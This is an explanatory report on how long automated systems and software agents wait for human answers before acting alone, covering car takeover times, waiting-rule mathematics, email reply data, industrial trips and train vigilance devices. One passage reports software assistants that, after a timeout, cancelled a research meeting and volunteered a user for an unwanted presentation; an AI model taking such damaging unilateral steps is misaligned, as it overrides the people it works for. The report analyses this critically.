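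The simulator findings have other limits. Every takeover required the same maneuver, a single lane change around a crash. Requests came within 30 to 60 seconds of the automation starting, whereas a car owner may have been watching a film for an hour. Participants also practiced for ten minutes before taking over nine times, so by the end they knew well what the beeps meant. Five to six seconds is therefore better treated as a starting point than as a safe minimum.

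A longer budget isn't always better, although the evidence against long budgets is weaker than the evidence against short ones. Liang and colleagues conclude from their review that outcomes improve as the budget rises above the takeover time, then worsen once it becomes unnecessarily long. They cite Huang and Pitts (2022), who warn that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond. *Effects of time interval and request modality on driver takeover responses* (2025), an experiment with two-stage warnings, found that drivers preferred an interval of seven seconds and that with nine seconds they paid more attention to their previous activity. The best length also differs between experiments. When Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave drivers buffers of three to six seconds, all the drivers took over successfully and most preferred four.

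UNECE's legal minimum of ten seconds is already longer than most of these budgets. It also ends when the car starts to brake, while the budgets in the experiments run until collision. At 130 km/h, a car that waits ten seconds and then stops gently has to send its request 14.5 seconds before it would reach the obstacle at full speed, which is four seconds more than the Delft rule allows the driver with the phone.

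With a kilometer of notice, the car can use two signals, the first to get the driver to put the phone down and look up, and the second to request the takeover. This avoids a choice between a late request and one so early that it seems like a false alarm. The second signal still has to come early enough for the car to wait ten seconds for a response and, if none comes, stop.

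## How long to wait before acting without an answer

UNECE sets a minimum wait of ten seconds for cars, but most designers have no such rule and must choose a limit themselves. They must weigh what is lost by waiting against what is lost by giving up. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* gives the everyday example of someone who waits 15 minutes for a bus and then takes a taxi that was available all along. Switching makes sense if 15 minutes without a bus are a reason to expect a longer wait than before, though it can look inconsistent because the taxi costs the same as it did at the start.

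### The basic rule

Suppose a software agent is ordering parts and asks a manager for the latest acceptable delivery date. Each minute of waiting costs c, because the order is late. If the agent gives up, it shelves the order and the manager has to restart it later, which costs F. The answer takes a random time T. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the answer has not arrived by time t. If the agent gives up at time τ, its expected cost is:

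C(τ) = c × E[min(T, τ)] + F × S(τ)

The first term is the average waiting time multiplied by the loss per unit of time. The second is the loss from using the fallback multiplied by the chance that the agent needs it.

Now let the agent wait slightly longer. The change matters only if the answer is still missing at τ, which has probability S(τ). In that case the agent pays c per extra minute, but the answer may arrive and save it the fallback. The chance per minute of that happening is the hazard rate h(τ), the rate at which answers arrive among requests that are still open. The slope of the cost curve is therefore:

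dC/dτ = S(τ) × (c − F × h(τ))

The agent should keep waiting while h, the chance that an answer arrives in the next minute, is above c/F, where c is the loss from a minute of waiting and F is the loss from using the fallback. If c is 1 and F is 20, the agent should wait as long as that chance is above 5 percent. The time it has already waited matters only as evidence of how likely an answer is in the next minute.

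Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), in *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues*, derived the same condition for callers on hold, with the value of being served in place of F.

### When silence predicts more silence

If answer times follow an exponential distribution, the hazard rate is constant. An agent that has waited ten minutes without an answer is as likely to get one in the next minute as it was in the first, so the choice between waiting and acting doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. With c = 1 and F = 20, the agent should keep waiting until an answer arrives if answers take less than 20 minutes on average, and should act immediately if they take more.

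The hazard of a lognormal curve is low at first, because nobody can read and answer a question instantly, then rises to a peak and falls, so it can cross c/F twice. Mandelbaum and Shimkin show that the first crossing is the worst moment to give up, because the agent has already waited while answers were unlikely and quits just as they become likely. The best choice is either to give up immediately or to wait until the second crossing, and the designer has to compare the expected losses of the two.

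When answer times are long-tailed, the chance of getting an answer in the next moment keeps falling as the wait goes on. Sherzer and Kerner (2017), in *Customers' abandonment strategy in an M/G/1 queue*, explain how this can arise using the example of a queue at a train ticket machine. Regular passengers need a few seconds, and newcomers need much longer. If the person at the machine has not finished after those few seconds, they are probably a newcomer, so the expected remaining time goes up.

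A request can also get lost. In Mandelbaum and Shimkin's first model, callers hung up either at once or never. But AT&T had found that 44 percent hung up when they had to wait 15 seconds and 69 percent when they had to wait 30, so Mandelbaum and Shimkin added a small probability that the system had lost the call. An early example comes from Stockholm, where telephone subscribers who misdialed sometimes heard no ringing tone and could have waited indefinitely.

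Even a small chance that a request was lost changes how long the agent should wait. If answer times are exponentially distributed with a median of 3.9 minutes and every request arrives, the agent should wait forever. But if one request in ten never reaches the manager, the agent should wait at most about 18 minutes. After that long without an answer, the probability that the request was lost has risen from 10 to about 72 percent.

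### A worked example

Suppose the manager's answers have a long tail, with time in minutes:

S(t) = (5 / (5 + t))^1.2

The hazard rate is then 1.2 / (5 + t). It starts at 24 percent per minute and falls to 5 percent per minute at minute 19, so with c = 1 and F = 20 the agent should stop waiting after 19 minutes.

| Give up after | Requests still unanswered | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 20.0 |
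| 5 minutes | 44% | 11.9 |
| 10 minutes | 27% | 10.3 |
| 19 minutes | 15% | 9.8 |
| 40 minutes | 7% | 10.3 |
| 120 minutes | 2% | 12.3 |
| Never | 0% | 25.0 |

Waiting forever is worse on average than giving up immediately, even though the median answer takes 3.9 minutes, because a few answers take hours. After 19 minutes without an answer, half of the outstanding answers will still arrive within another 19 minutes, but the expected further wait is 120 minutes because some of the others arrive extremely late.

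The cost curve is also very flat near its lowest point. For any limit between 10 and 40 minutes, the cost is at most 6 percent above the minimum. A designer who knows the answer times only roughly can therefore still choose a good limit, if one exists.

### Deadlines, rising costs and other work

A hard deadline overrides the rule. With the overflowing tank described earlier, for example, the system must start the fallback by minute 8, even though the hazard is still above 5 percent. With these answer times, 32 percent of requests would still be unanswered at that point, and the expected cost would be 10.7. If the deadline comes before any answer is likely, waiting has no benefit and the system should act at once.

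The deadline is often uncertain. Suppose each minute of waiting brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that causes a loss of 1,000 units. This adds about one unit per minute to the expected loss from waiting and shortens the best waiting limit from 19 minutes to about 7.

Each minute of waiting can also carry a larger penalty than the last. If the penalty per minute starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 every minute, the agent should give up after about 8 minutes. *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues* shows that a total penalty that grows faster than in proportion to the wait can produce a finite limit on waiting even when no request is lost.

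The opposite happens when the agent has other work to do. If it can spend the first 15 minutes comparing suppliers, waiting has no downside during that time, and it should still give up at minute 19. If it has 30 minutes of other work, it should wait the full 30 minutes and then give up immediately, because the hazard has already fallen to 3.4 percent.

Whether an agent has other work to do also affects when it should ask for help. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can search old records for the missing information, ask a person, or continue the rest of the task. An agent with work remaining should often ask immediately, since the person can reply while it works, whereas an agent with nothing left to do should often search first. In one example, one extra unit of work raises the probability that the person ends up answering from 50 to 75 percent. The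 number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

### Guessing, and steps that a late answer can undo

Instead of pausing the order, the agent could guess the delivery date and place the order. If the guess is wrong with probability p and a wrong order costs L, guessing costs pL on average. This is better than pausing only if pL is less than F, the cost of pausing. With F = 20 and L = 100, the agent may guess if it is wrong less than 20 percent of the time. With L = 10,000, it may guess only if it is wrong less than 0.2 percent of the time.

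A less harmful fallback also justifies a shorter wait. If pL is 10, the best limit is 7 minutes instead of 19. If pL is below about 4.2, the agent should not wait, because even the first minute of waiting does more harm than it prevents.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe software assistants that applied a timeout without comparing these costs. Their research group at the University of Southern California used the assistants to reschedule meetings and volunteer people for presentations. At first, an assistant that asked its user for a decision waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided by itself. After the limit passed, one assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and another volunteered its user for a presentation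 he didn't want to give.

A longer limit would have helped only if the users had answered soon afterwards. The more basic fault was that the assistants took damaging steps on weak information. Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a plan that weighs the quality of each possible decision, the probability of a reply over time, and the growing burden on everyone who is waiting. The plan could include minor steps that allow more time for a reply, such as moving a meeting back by 15 minutes. But these steps also cause disruption. Under the earlier rules, one assistant had postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

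A step that a late answer can still reverse is often better than either waiting or pausing. Suppose the agent's guess is wrong 10 percent of the time and a wrong order costs 500. Placing a final order immediately would cost 50 on average. Now suppose that the supplier accepts cancellations for an hour, at a cost of 5. The manager answers within the hour in 95 percent of cases, so a wrong order usually costs only the cancellation fee:

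0.1 × (0.954 × 5 + 0.046 × 500) ≈ 2.8

This is much less than the loss of 9.8 from waiting 19 minutes and then pausing. The agent should place the order at once and leave the question open, so that the manager can answer while the work continues. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open option value. The calculation assumes that the manager would notice a wrong order and that cancelling it would undo the harm. If the order has already disclosed a confidential design to the supplier, for example, cancelling it cannot fully undo the harm.

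### A limit for unknown answer times

A new system has no record of how long its users take to answer. Computer scientists study this situation as the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who does not know how many days the season will last can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b. Waiting another minute is like renting, and using the fallback is like buying.

The standard rule is to wait until the loss from waiting equals the loss from using the fallback, then use the fallback. With a loss of c = 1 per minute of waiting and F = 20 for the fallback, the system waits up to 20 minutes. If the answer comes within that time, the system loses only what it lost by waiting, which is the minimum possible. If the answer comes later, the system loses 40 in total, 20 from waiting and 20 from the fallback, while a system that knew the future would have used the fallback at once and lost 20. The total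 loss is therefore never more than twice the minimum.

No other fixed limit gives a better guarantee. If the system gives up after 10 minutes and the answer would have come a moment later, it loses 30, when it would have lost barely more than 10 by waiting. If it gives up after 30 minutes, it may lose 50 when it could have lost 20.

In the worked example, the 20-minute rule costs almost exactly the same as the best limit of 19 minutes, partly by luck. The hazard of a long-tailed curve is roughly a/t when t is large, where a is the exponent of the survival function, so the best limit is roughly a × F/c. The ski-rental rule is close to this when a is near 1, as it is here, but would wait too long if a were much smaller.

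Choosing the limit at random lowers the guaranteed ratio from 2 to about 1.58, but only on average. *Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) gives the best way to choose it, which in this example is to draw a limit between 0 and 20 minutes, favoring later ones. A system could still draw a limit of 30 seconds when the answer would have arrived after 40, and incur a penalty of 20.5 instead of about 0.7. Random limits are also hard to explain to the person whose answer arrived too late, so they are poorly suited to a safety fallback.

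According to *The Transactional Conflict Problem* (2018), a system that knows only the average wait can use it in a random strategy to improve the guarantee, if that average is less than about 0.84 times the fallback's cost. An average of 5 minutes would lower the ratio to about 1.17 in this example. But the long-tailed answers in the worked example average 25 minutes, which is too long for this result to apply.

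An estimate of the full distribution of waiting times is more useful than an average. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (Kim and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a ski season that lasts one day with 80 percent probability and five days with 20 percent. Buying skis immediately costs 3, and always renting, at 1 a day, costs 1.8 on average. Renting for one day and then buying if the season continues costs only 1.6 on average, but the average season length of 1.8 days would not suggest that plan.

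Kim and Fan calculate the best limit from the estimated curve, but because the curve may be wrong, they then restrict the result to a safe range around the ski-rental limit. A designer could allow anything between half and double that limit. In the worked example, the range would be 10 to 40 minutes, and the loss could never exceed about three times the optimum, however bad the estimate. This seems a sensible default for a system that is still collecting data.

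### How long people take to reply

For written requests, the largest body of evidence comes from email. Barabási (2005), in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, reported that the probability density of reply times falls roughly as 1/t, so most replies are quick and a few take extremely long. He attributed this to people always doing the most important item on their list first, so that an unimportant one waits until everything above it is done. In his simulations, a list of two items was enough to produce the long tail, while handling items in random order produced an exponential distribution.

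Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral reanalyzed the same records, covering 3,188 university accounts over 83 days, in *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*. They found that two overlapping lognormal curves fit the reply times far better, with most replies around a peak at one hour and the rest around another at two days. They also timed themselves answering "yes" to emails without reading them and needed at least six seconds, yet about 1 percent of the replies in Barabási's plot were faster than that. In an earlier comment, they objected that the version of the priority model meant to fit best has people carry out 99.9 percent of tasks immediately.

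In *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*, Barabási, Goh and Vazquez answered that both kinds of curve start from the same 1/t shape and that these records are too short to tell their tails apart. They added that many people do reply the first time they see a message. Stouffer and colleagues have the stronger statistical case, because they tested the 1/t curve only over the range where Barabási said it applied, and it still fit worse. Both sides relied on records that do not show which messages are replies, so an unrelated email sent three days later counts as a very slow answer.

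Under both curves, the chance that an unanswered request will get a reply in the next minute falls for hours after the first quick replies, so a designer has reason to set a finite limit whichever curve is right. The second peak matters if the fallback is bad enough to justify waiting for days, because an agent could give up shortly before replies pick up again.

*Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) uses a much larger dataset, covering 2 million Yahoo Mail users. It measures reply times between pairs who had each sent the other at least five replies. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90 percent within a day, but the mean was 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours. A lognormal curve with this median and mean would put 91 percent of replies within a day, which fits the data well. On that curve, waiting beyond the 47th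 minute is worthwhile only if the fallback is worse than about two and a half hours of delay. After a full day of silence, it has to be worse than about 33 hours of delay.

Reply times also vary in ways that a system can observe. Replies from phones took a median of 28 minutes, and those from desktop computers took 62. Messages that arrived at night or on a weekend got slower replies. The best predictor was the person's own past median reply time, so a system that asks the same user repeatedly should learn that user's habits. A question sent at midnight also needs a different time limit from one sent at noon. If the manager is asleep for the next eight hours, and each minute of waiting is a twentieth as bad as using the fallback, the agent should use the fallback immediately instead of waiting 19 minutes first.

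These reply times leave out every message that nobody answered. Kooti and colleagues found that people replied to about 25 percent of their emails on quiet days and to less than 5 percent on days when they received around 100. Many of those emails were advertisements, but the share answered also fell among messages from contacts. The replies people did send came faster on busy days, so a designer who looked only at reply times would wrongly conclude that busy users are more responsive. If only a quarter of requests ever got an answer, waiting beyond the 47th minute would be worthwhile only if the fallback were worse than about 17 hours of delay.

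### Where the model can mislead

Estimates of the tail are unreliable, but they affect the best limit less than they affect the mean answer time. If the exponent in the worked example were 1.05 instead of 1.2, the mean would quadruple from 25 to 100 minutes, while the best limit would only fall from 19 to 16 minutes. The rule depends on the hazard around the time of giving up, which is much easier to measure than the hazard days later. A system that closes the question when it gives up cannot record the answers that would have come later, so it should keep the question open and log late answers even when it no longer needs them.

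Silence is more dangerous when many questions go unanswered for the same reason. Suppose ten agents send questions to one manager. If each question independently had a 15 percent chance of being open after 19 minutes, the chance that all ten were open would be about one in 150 million. If the manager is on a flight, all ten will almost certainly be open. All ten fallbacks then start at once, and together they may cost far more than ten times F, for instance if the manager has to restart every order on the same morning. An agent whose question goes unanswered should check whether other questions to the same person are also open, and shorten its wait if they are. Passing the question to a second person helps only if whatever keeps the first from answering doesn't also affect the second.

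Questions also delay each other when nothing has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues estimate the added penalty for each pair of tasks that share one person. In their example, the manager is available half the time, and two finished tasks need only an answer. If each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one task and 1 for the other, sharing the manager adds an expected penalty of 2, because the less urgent task waits two more periods. They also prove that no priority score calculated separately for each task can always pick the right question to answer first, because adding a third task can reverse the order of the other two. Their method accounts for these pairwise penalties, and its total penalty was on average 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. By the same logic, a time limit set separately for each question will probably be wrong when the person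 is busy.

The hardest number to supply is F/c, the number of minutes of waiting that would be as bad as the fallback. For a late order, both can be measured in money. For a car that stops in its lane, the designer has to compare a longer wait for the driver with the risk of injuring someone in another car. In the worked example, a tenfold disagreement about F moves the limit from 19 minutes to 235, far more than any plausible error in the tail would, and the formula cannot settle that disagreement. Designers could instead set a maximum acceptable probability of serious harm first, then use the formula only to choose among the time limits that stay within it.

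## Automatic trips in industrial plants

Process engineers usually start from the highest accident frequency they are willing to accept and work out how reliable each safeguard must be to stay below it. If an operator's failure to respond would push the frequency above that limit, they install a trip, an automatic shutdown that needs no human decision. Most plants are also reasonably safe when stopped, unlike a car on a motorway. For example, a tank stops filling once its inlet valve closes.

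Engineers also put little trust in safeguards that depend on people. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) cites an industry ranking that places written procedures last, below emergency shutdown systems. Procedures work only if people make correct decisions in time, perhaps while tired or under stress.

### How fast a trip has to be

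The chain of equipment that performs one trip is called a safety instrumented function. A sensor detects the dangerous condition, a logic solver (a dedicated computer or a relay circuit) triggers the trip, and a final element, usually a valve, carries it out. The chain has to finish within the process safety time, which the standard IEC 61508 counts from the original failure, according to *Process Safety Time* by EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users.

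The tank that overflows ten minutes after a failure fills with petrol at 900 cubic meters an hour. Its high-level switch reacts when there is room for only 45 cubic meters more, three minutes before the overflow. A common design rule allows the automatic trip half of the process safety time, which is 90 seconds here.

| Part | When new | After ten years of fouling |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 5 s | 10 s |
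| Logic solver | 1 s | 1 s |
| Valve | 60 s | 121 s |
| Total | 66 s | 132 s |

The margin allows for equipment slowing down over time, as valves stick and dirt makes sensors sluggish. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, points out that the half rule amounts to assuming that response time doubles over ten years, or grows by about 7 percent a year, whatever the equipment. He suggests 7 percent as a default for dirty service, and the last column of the table uses that rate. For clean sensors and valves he suggests 2 percent, which would bring the total to only 80 seconds. At 10 percent the total would reach 178 seconds, and the tank would overflow if a switch reacted even ten seconds late.

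Dearden counts from the trip point instead of the original failure because, in this example, the starting point matters more than the margin. Half of the full ten minutes would be five, but only three minutes remain when the switch reacts. A speaker on the *Functional Safety Podcast*, produced by the safety consultancy Kenexis, calls the official definition only partly helpful for this purpose and describes work on a separate term, maximum equipment response time.

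Some processes leave far less time. If a reactor would rupture 40 seconds after the trip point, the half rule allows 20 seconds for the sensor, logic solver and valve to respond. With the same sensor and logic solver, the valve would have to close within 14 seconds. An operator would have time to do little more than read the alarm.

### What an operator's answer counts for

A trip is rarely the only safeguard. When a vessel is being filled, the control system normally stops the flow. If it fails, an alarm alerts the operator, and if the operator does not respond, the trip closes the valve. On a pressurized vessel, a relief device opens if the pressure still rises. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, a trade article, explains that engineers call these safeguards layers of protection and multiply their probabilities of failure.

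Suppose a tank's control system fails once in ten years and the company accepts one overflow in 3,000 years. If the operator misses one alarm in ten, the automatic trip can fail at most one time in 30. If the company does not count on the operator to respond, the trip can fail at most one time in 300.

The standards classify trips by safety integrity level. A level 1 trip fails between one time in 10 and one in 100, a level 2 trip fails between one time in 100 and one in 1,000, and each higher level is ten times more reliable than the one before. In the example, counting on the operator lowers the required trip from level 2 to level 1. That saves money, so companies have a reason to rate their operators generously.

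An alarm that relies on an operator's response is usually assumed to fail one time in ten. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot (2022) asks whether companies do enough to make sure the response succeeds 90 percent of the time. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* notes that human error rates are hard to measure at a site, which is one reason some companies give operators no credit in their risk analyses.

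Any layer that counts must be independent of the original failure and of the other layers, capable of preventing the accident, properly maintained, and proven to be as reliable as the company assumes. For an operator, this has several practical consequences:

- The alarm needs its own working sensor. An alarm that reads the same faulty gauge as the control system will probably fail with it.
- The operator must be present and free to act. The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a consultancy's guide, gives the counterexample of someone who is busy unloading a tanker.
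- The response needs a definition in advance, and the alarm must come early enough for the operator to carry it out, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive.
- If the operator can act from the control room, companies typically require at least 10 to 15 minutes, as The Petro Solutions reports.

The time requirement uses up storage space. If a 6,000-cubic-meter tank fills at 900 cubic meters an hour, an alarm that sounds 15 minutes before the trip point has to be set 225 cubic meters below it, which is almost 4 percent of the tank's capacity.

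A hazard study by the Process Improvement Institute (2026) illustrates these conditions. Operators had to switch from one storage sphere to another before the first ran low. The study did not count the ordinary level alarm as protection, because its failure could be part of the cause. It did count a second alarm, from separate safety transmitters, as a possible human layer of protection, because operators had more than 60 minutes to respond. It still recommended including the response in a troubleshooting guide.

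The international standard IEC 62682 defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response. It sets requirements, whereas the widely used guide EEMUA 191 only gives advice (IChemE, 2021). HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* applies the standard to major hazards. Alarms for these hazards need more training, testing and documentation than ordinary ones. If a company claims that the alarm and operator together reduce the risk by a factor of more than ten, HSE treats the whole chain, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for trips.

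### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear regulators want people to have much more time to respond. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to cope for about 30 minutes before anyone has to act. It also quotes the association of western European regulators, which sets the same period for reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gives the examples of 30 minutes for control room actions and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

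ONR counts the 30 minutes from when the control room receives an indication of the problem, while the European regulators count from the initiating event. If a fault takes five minutes to show up in the control room, the plant has to stay safe without human help for 35 minutes under the British rule and 30 under the European one.

Suppose operators need 20 minutes to diagnose a fault and five minutes to start a cooling system, which is the fallback. In the safety case, the plant's formal argument that it is safe, operators cannot be assumed to begin the five-minute startup before minute 30, so the cooling counts as started at minute 35. If the diagnosis takes 40 minutes, that becomes minute 45. Either time must be earlier than the latest time at which the cooling can start.

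ONR describes the 30 minutes as a design principle that makes companies build safety systems large enough to work alone at first. The figure does not come from a study of how long operators need. The reasoning is that people make the most mistakes just after an accident begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. Operators may still start a safety system early or repair one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off a system that is responding correctly to a continuing demand.

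The convention applies only to the cautious analysis of accidents that the plant must be able to withstand. When companies estimate overall accident probabilities, ONR lets them use realistic response times. It also accepts shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver, for example, is already controlling the load, receives a clear signal, and can make almost any fault safe by stopping the crane. A Level 3 driver watching a film also receives a clear signal but is not engaged in driving, so the crane example is weak support for short takeover times.

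### Buncefield

Giving people a long time to respond does not help if they receive no alarm. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot north of London. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the Competent Authority (Britain's safety and environmental regulators), describes how the level gauge froze at 3:05 the next morning while the tank continued to fill. The supervisors normally relied on the tank's three high-level alarms to control the filling, but all three depended on the gauge's reading, so none sounded.

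The tank had a separate high-level switch that should have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm, but it did neither. Petrol began to spill at 5:37, two and a half hours after the gauge froze. Over 250,000 liters had escaped by the time a vapor cloud exploded just after 6:01, injuring more than 40 people.

The switch had failed because a padlock was missing. The switch had a lever for routine tests, and the padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The installers thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so they left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in its lowest position after a test or drop there by itself, which disabled the switch.

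The gauge had stuck 14 times in about three months, but staff did not record every failure, and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were. The depot had also used Tank 912 for about three months in 2004 with a switch it knew was broken, and another busy petrol tank for at least nine months with no switch. Although the gauge and the switch were nominally separate layers of protection, one contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the switch, and the depot's managers did not check either adequately. When weak maintenance affects both layers, multiplying their failure probabilities greatly underestimates the chance that both will fail.

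A working alarm might also have given less warning than its designers expected. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic meters an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. An alarm set to give 15 minutes' warning at the lower flow would give just over nine at the higher one.

The Competent Authority concluded that protection against overfilling should be independent of normal monitoring and should not rely on operators answering alarms. Specific guidance for tanks of this type takes precedence over HSE's general guidance on alarms.

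### Texas City

Nine months earlier, on 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit with a 170-foot distillation tower. The CSB found that one high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion ten hours later. A second alarm, from a separate switch, never sounded. Operators routinely filled the tower above the level in the startup procedure, so an active high-level alarm was normal during startup and meant little to them.

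The night shift stopped the startup, and the day shift resumed pumping at 9:51 a.m. with the tower's outlet valve closed. The level transmitter spanned only the bottom nine feet of the tower. It measured buoyancy, so once it was submerged, its reading fell as the liquid warmed and became less dense.

| Time | Level shown | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
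| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The operators thought the falling reading was normal for a tower that was heating up. They opened the outlet shortly before 1 p.m., but the liquid kept expanding and spilled over the top. The relief valves, the last layer of protection, then opened as they should. This protected the equipment but sent the liquid to a drum whose stack was open to the air, releasing fuel among the workers. The vapor exploded at 1:20 p.m., killing 15 people and injuring 180.

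The tower had no automatic shutdown for a high level. A trip wired to the first alarm's transmitter would have cut the feed at 3:09 a.m., when the reading was still accurate enough, if nobody had disabled the trip for the startup. A trip wired to the second switch would have failed, as that switch's alarm did. CSB therefore recommends redundant instruments and a highly reliable trip for towers where overfilling could have severe consequences. HSE had already recommended an automatic device, such as one that shuts off the feed, after an overfilled tower led to an explosion at a Welsh refinery in 1994.

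Another trip contributed to the high level. The furnace that heated the tower's liquid shut down automatically if too little liquid flowed through it, which protected its tubes from overheating. Operators said that if they held the tower at 50 percent, as the procedure required, the level might drop far enough to shut down the furnace and interrupt the startup. They kept it higher. Any trip that interrupts work gives people a reason to stay away from its limit, and here that meant keeping more liquid in the tower, which was dangerous.

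### False trips and the price of stopping

A trip can also shut down a plant that has nothing wrong with it, which must then be restarted. The CSB cites an industry guide that found incidents happen five times more often during startup than during normal operation, even though startup takes up only a small part of a plant's life. If the tank's trip is needed once in ten years but activates falsely once a year, it causes ten unnecessary restarts for every useful shutdown.

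Designers can reduce false trips by comparing several sensors. Suppose the sensors fail independently, and at any moment each has a 1 percent chance of missing a high level and a 1 percent chance of reporting one that does not exist.

| Arrangement | Misses a real high level | Trips falsely |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
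| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three voting is about 33 times better than a single sensor on both counts. It also lets technicians test one sensor while the other two stay in service. However, the third sensor adds expense, and voting doesn't help if a single valve sticks or if all the sensors share a flaw. Three transmitters like the one at Texas City would all have shown the same falling level in an overfilled tower.

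People who have seen many false trips may switch the trip off. The Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* notes that there are also legitimate reasons to do so, such as maintenance. If a trip fails only one time in 100, switching it off for less than four days a year roughly doubles the chance that it will be unavailable when needed. A bypass therefore needs a time limit and a substitute safeguard, and dangerous operations such as filling should stop if there is no substitute.

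### Recent changes to the standards

The main rules have changed little in recent years. The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61511 set still contains the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects a third edition of the parent standard, IEC 61508, in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). ONR's 2024 review kept the 30-minute convention.

The alarm guide, EEMUA 191, has changed more. PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the guide's fourth edition has a new structure, updated terms and new material on remote sites. IEC 62682 and its American counterpart, ISA-18.2, are aligned with the guide. The material on remote sites is useful because an operator who has to travel to a valve may need far more than 15 minutes.

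Engineers still disagree about whether a person can be part of a trip. In another episode of Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, the company's president, Ed Marszal, argues that an alarm that prompts someone to press a button is not a safety instrumented function, because it has no automatic loop. HSE accepts that an operator can be part of such a function. Marszal's definition is tidier, but HSE's approach has a practical advantage when a company relies heavily on an operator, because it requires the same evidence and testing for the operator's response as for the equipment.

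## Detecting an unresponsive operator in trains and aircraft

Like most industrial plants, a train is usually safe once it stops, but it is hard to know when to stop it. The driver is already in control, so there is no need for a takeover request, and a driver who has collapsed may leave the controls exactly where an alert driver would hold them. Railways have therefore tried several ways to check whether the driver can still respond.

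### The dead-man's control

The oldest method is a handle or pedal that the driver has to hold down. If the driver releases it, the train cuts its power and brakes. Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005) defines a dead-man device as one that reacts when a continuous input from the driver stops. The device needs no timer, so it acts at once when a driver falls away from the controls, but a slumped body can keep pressing the pedal.

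The Tangara trains of New South Wales had a pedal that was meant to detect an unresponsive driver. The driver had to hold the pedal in a middle position, and pressing too lightly or too hard triggered the emergency brakes. Drivers could use a twist handle on the power controller instead.

On 31 January 2003, a Tangara train carrying 47 passengers overturned on a curve about 2 km south of Waterfall station, killing the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found it highly probable that a medical condition had incapacitated the driver shortly after the train left the station, with the controller at full power. According to Research Data Australia, the official inquiry that followed concluded that he had suffered a cardiac arrest. The train entered the curve at about 117 km/h, above the speed of about 110 km/h at which it would overturn.

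The pedal worked as designed when investigators tested it. A Tangara pedal took 84 to 96 newtons to set, but released only when the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, roughly the weight of a 4 to 5.5 kg object. Investigators asked police volunteers of the driver's build to pretend to be unconscious in a simulator. The driver weighed about 118 kg, and every volunteer over 110 kg who had both feet well forward held the pedal in place with the weight of their legs alone.

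The State Rail Authority, which operated the trains, had known about the problem for 14 years. In November 1988, the year the trains entered service, an instructor reported that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. In 1991 the manufacturer accepted that this was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. Some drivers also defeated the pedal on purpose. Investigators sampled 29 cars and found that all of them had wear marks that matched a flag handle wedged between the desk and the pedal.

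The train also had a guard with his own emergency brake, but he did not realize anything was wrong until the train failed to brake at the usual place. His training had not covered how to recognize a runaway train. At least 37 percent of trains had broken the speed limit on that stretch during January, so a fast approach to the curve was not unusual.

### Alerters

An alerter, also called a vigilance control, requires the driver to act from time to time rather than hold a control down. A timer restarts whenever the driver moves a control. If the driver does nothing for long enough, a light comes on, then an alarm sounds, and then the train brakes automatically. Because ordinary driving resets the timer, a busy driver may rarely notice the alerter.

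The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) sets the timing for US locomotives in section 229.140 of title 49:

interval in seconds = 2,400 / speed in miles per hour

At 60 mph, the alarm sounds after 40 seconds without a control movement, and the rule allows it to be up to 10 seconds early or late. At any speed below 20 mph, the interval is 110 to 130 seconds. On locomotives that entered service from June 2013, the light must come on at least five seconds before the alarm.

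Under the formula, a train traveling at any speed above 20 mph covers the same distance in the calculated interval, two-thirds of a mile (just over a kilometer). This sensibly limits how far a train can run without a response from its driver, but it doesn't account for hazards ahead, such as a sharp curve less than two-thirds of a mile away.

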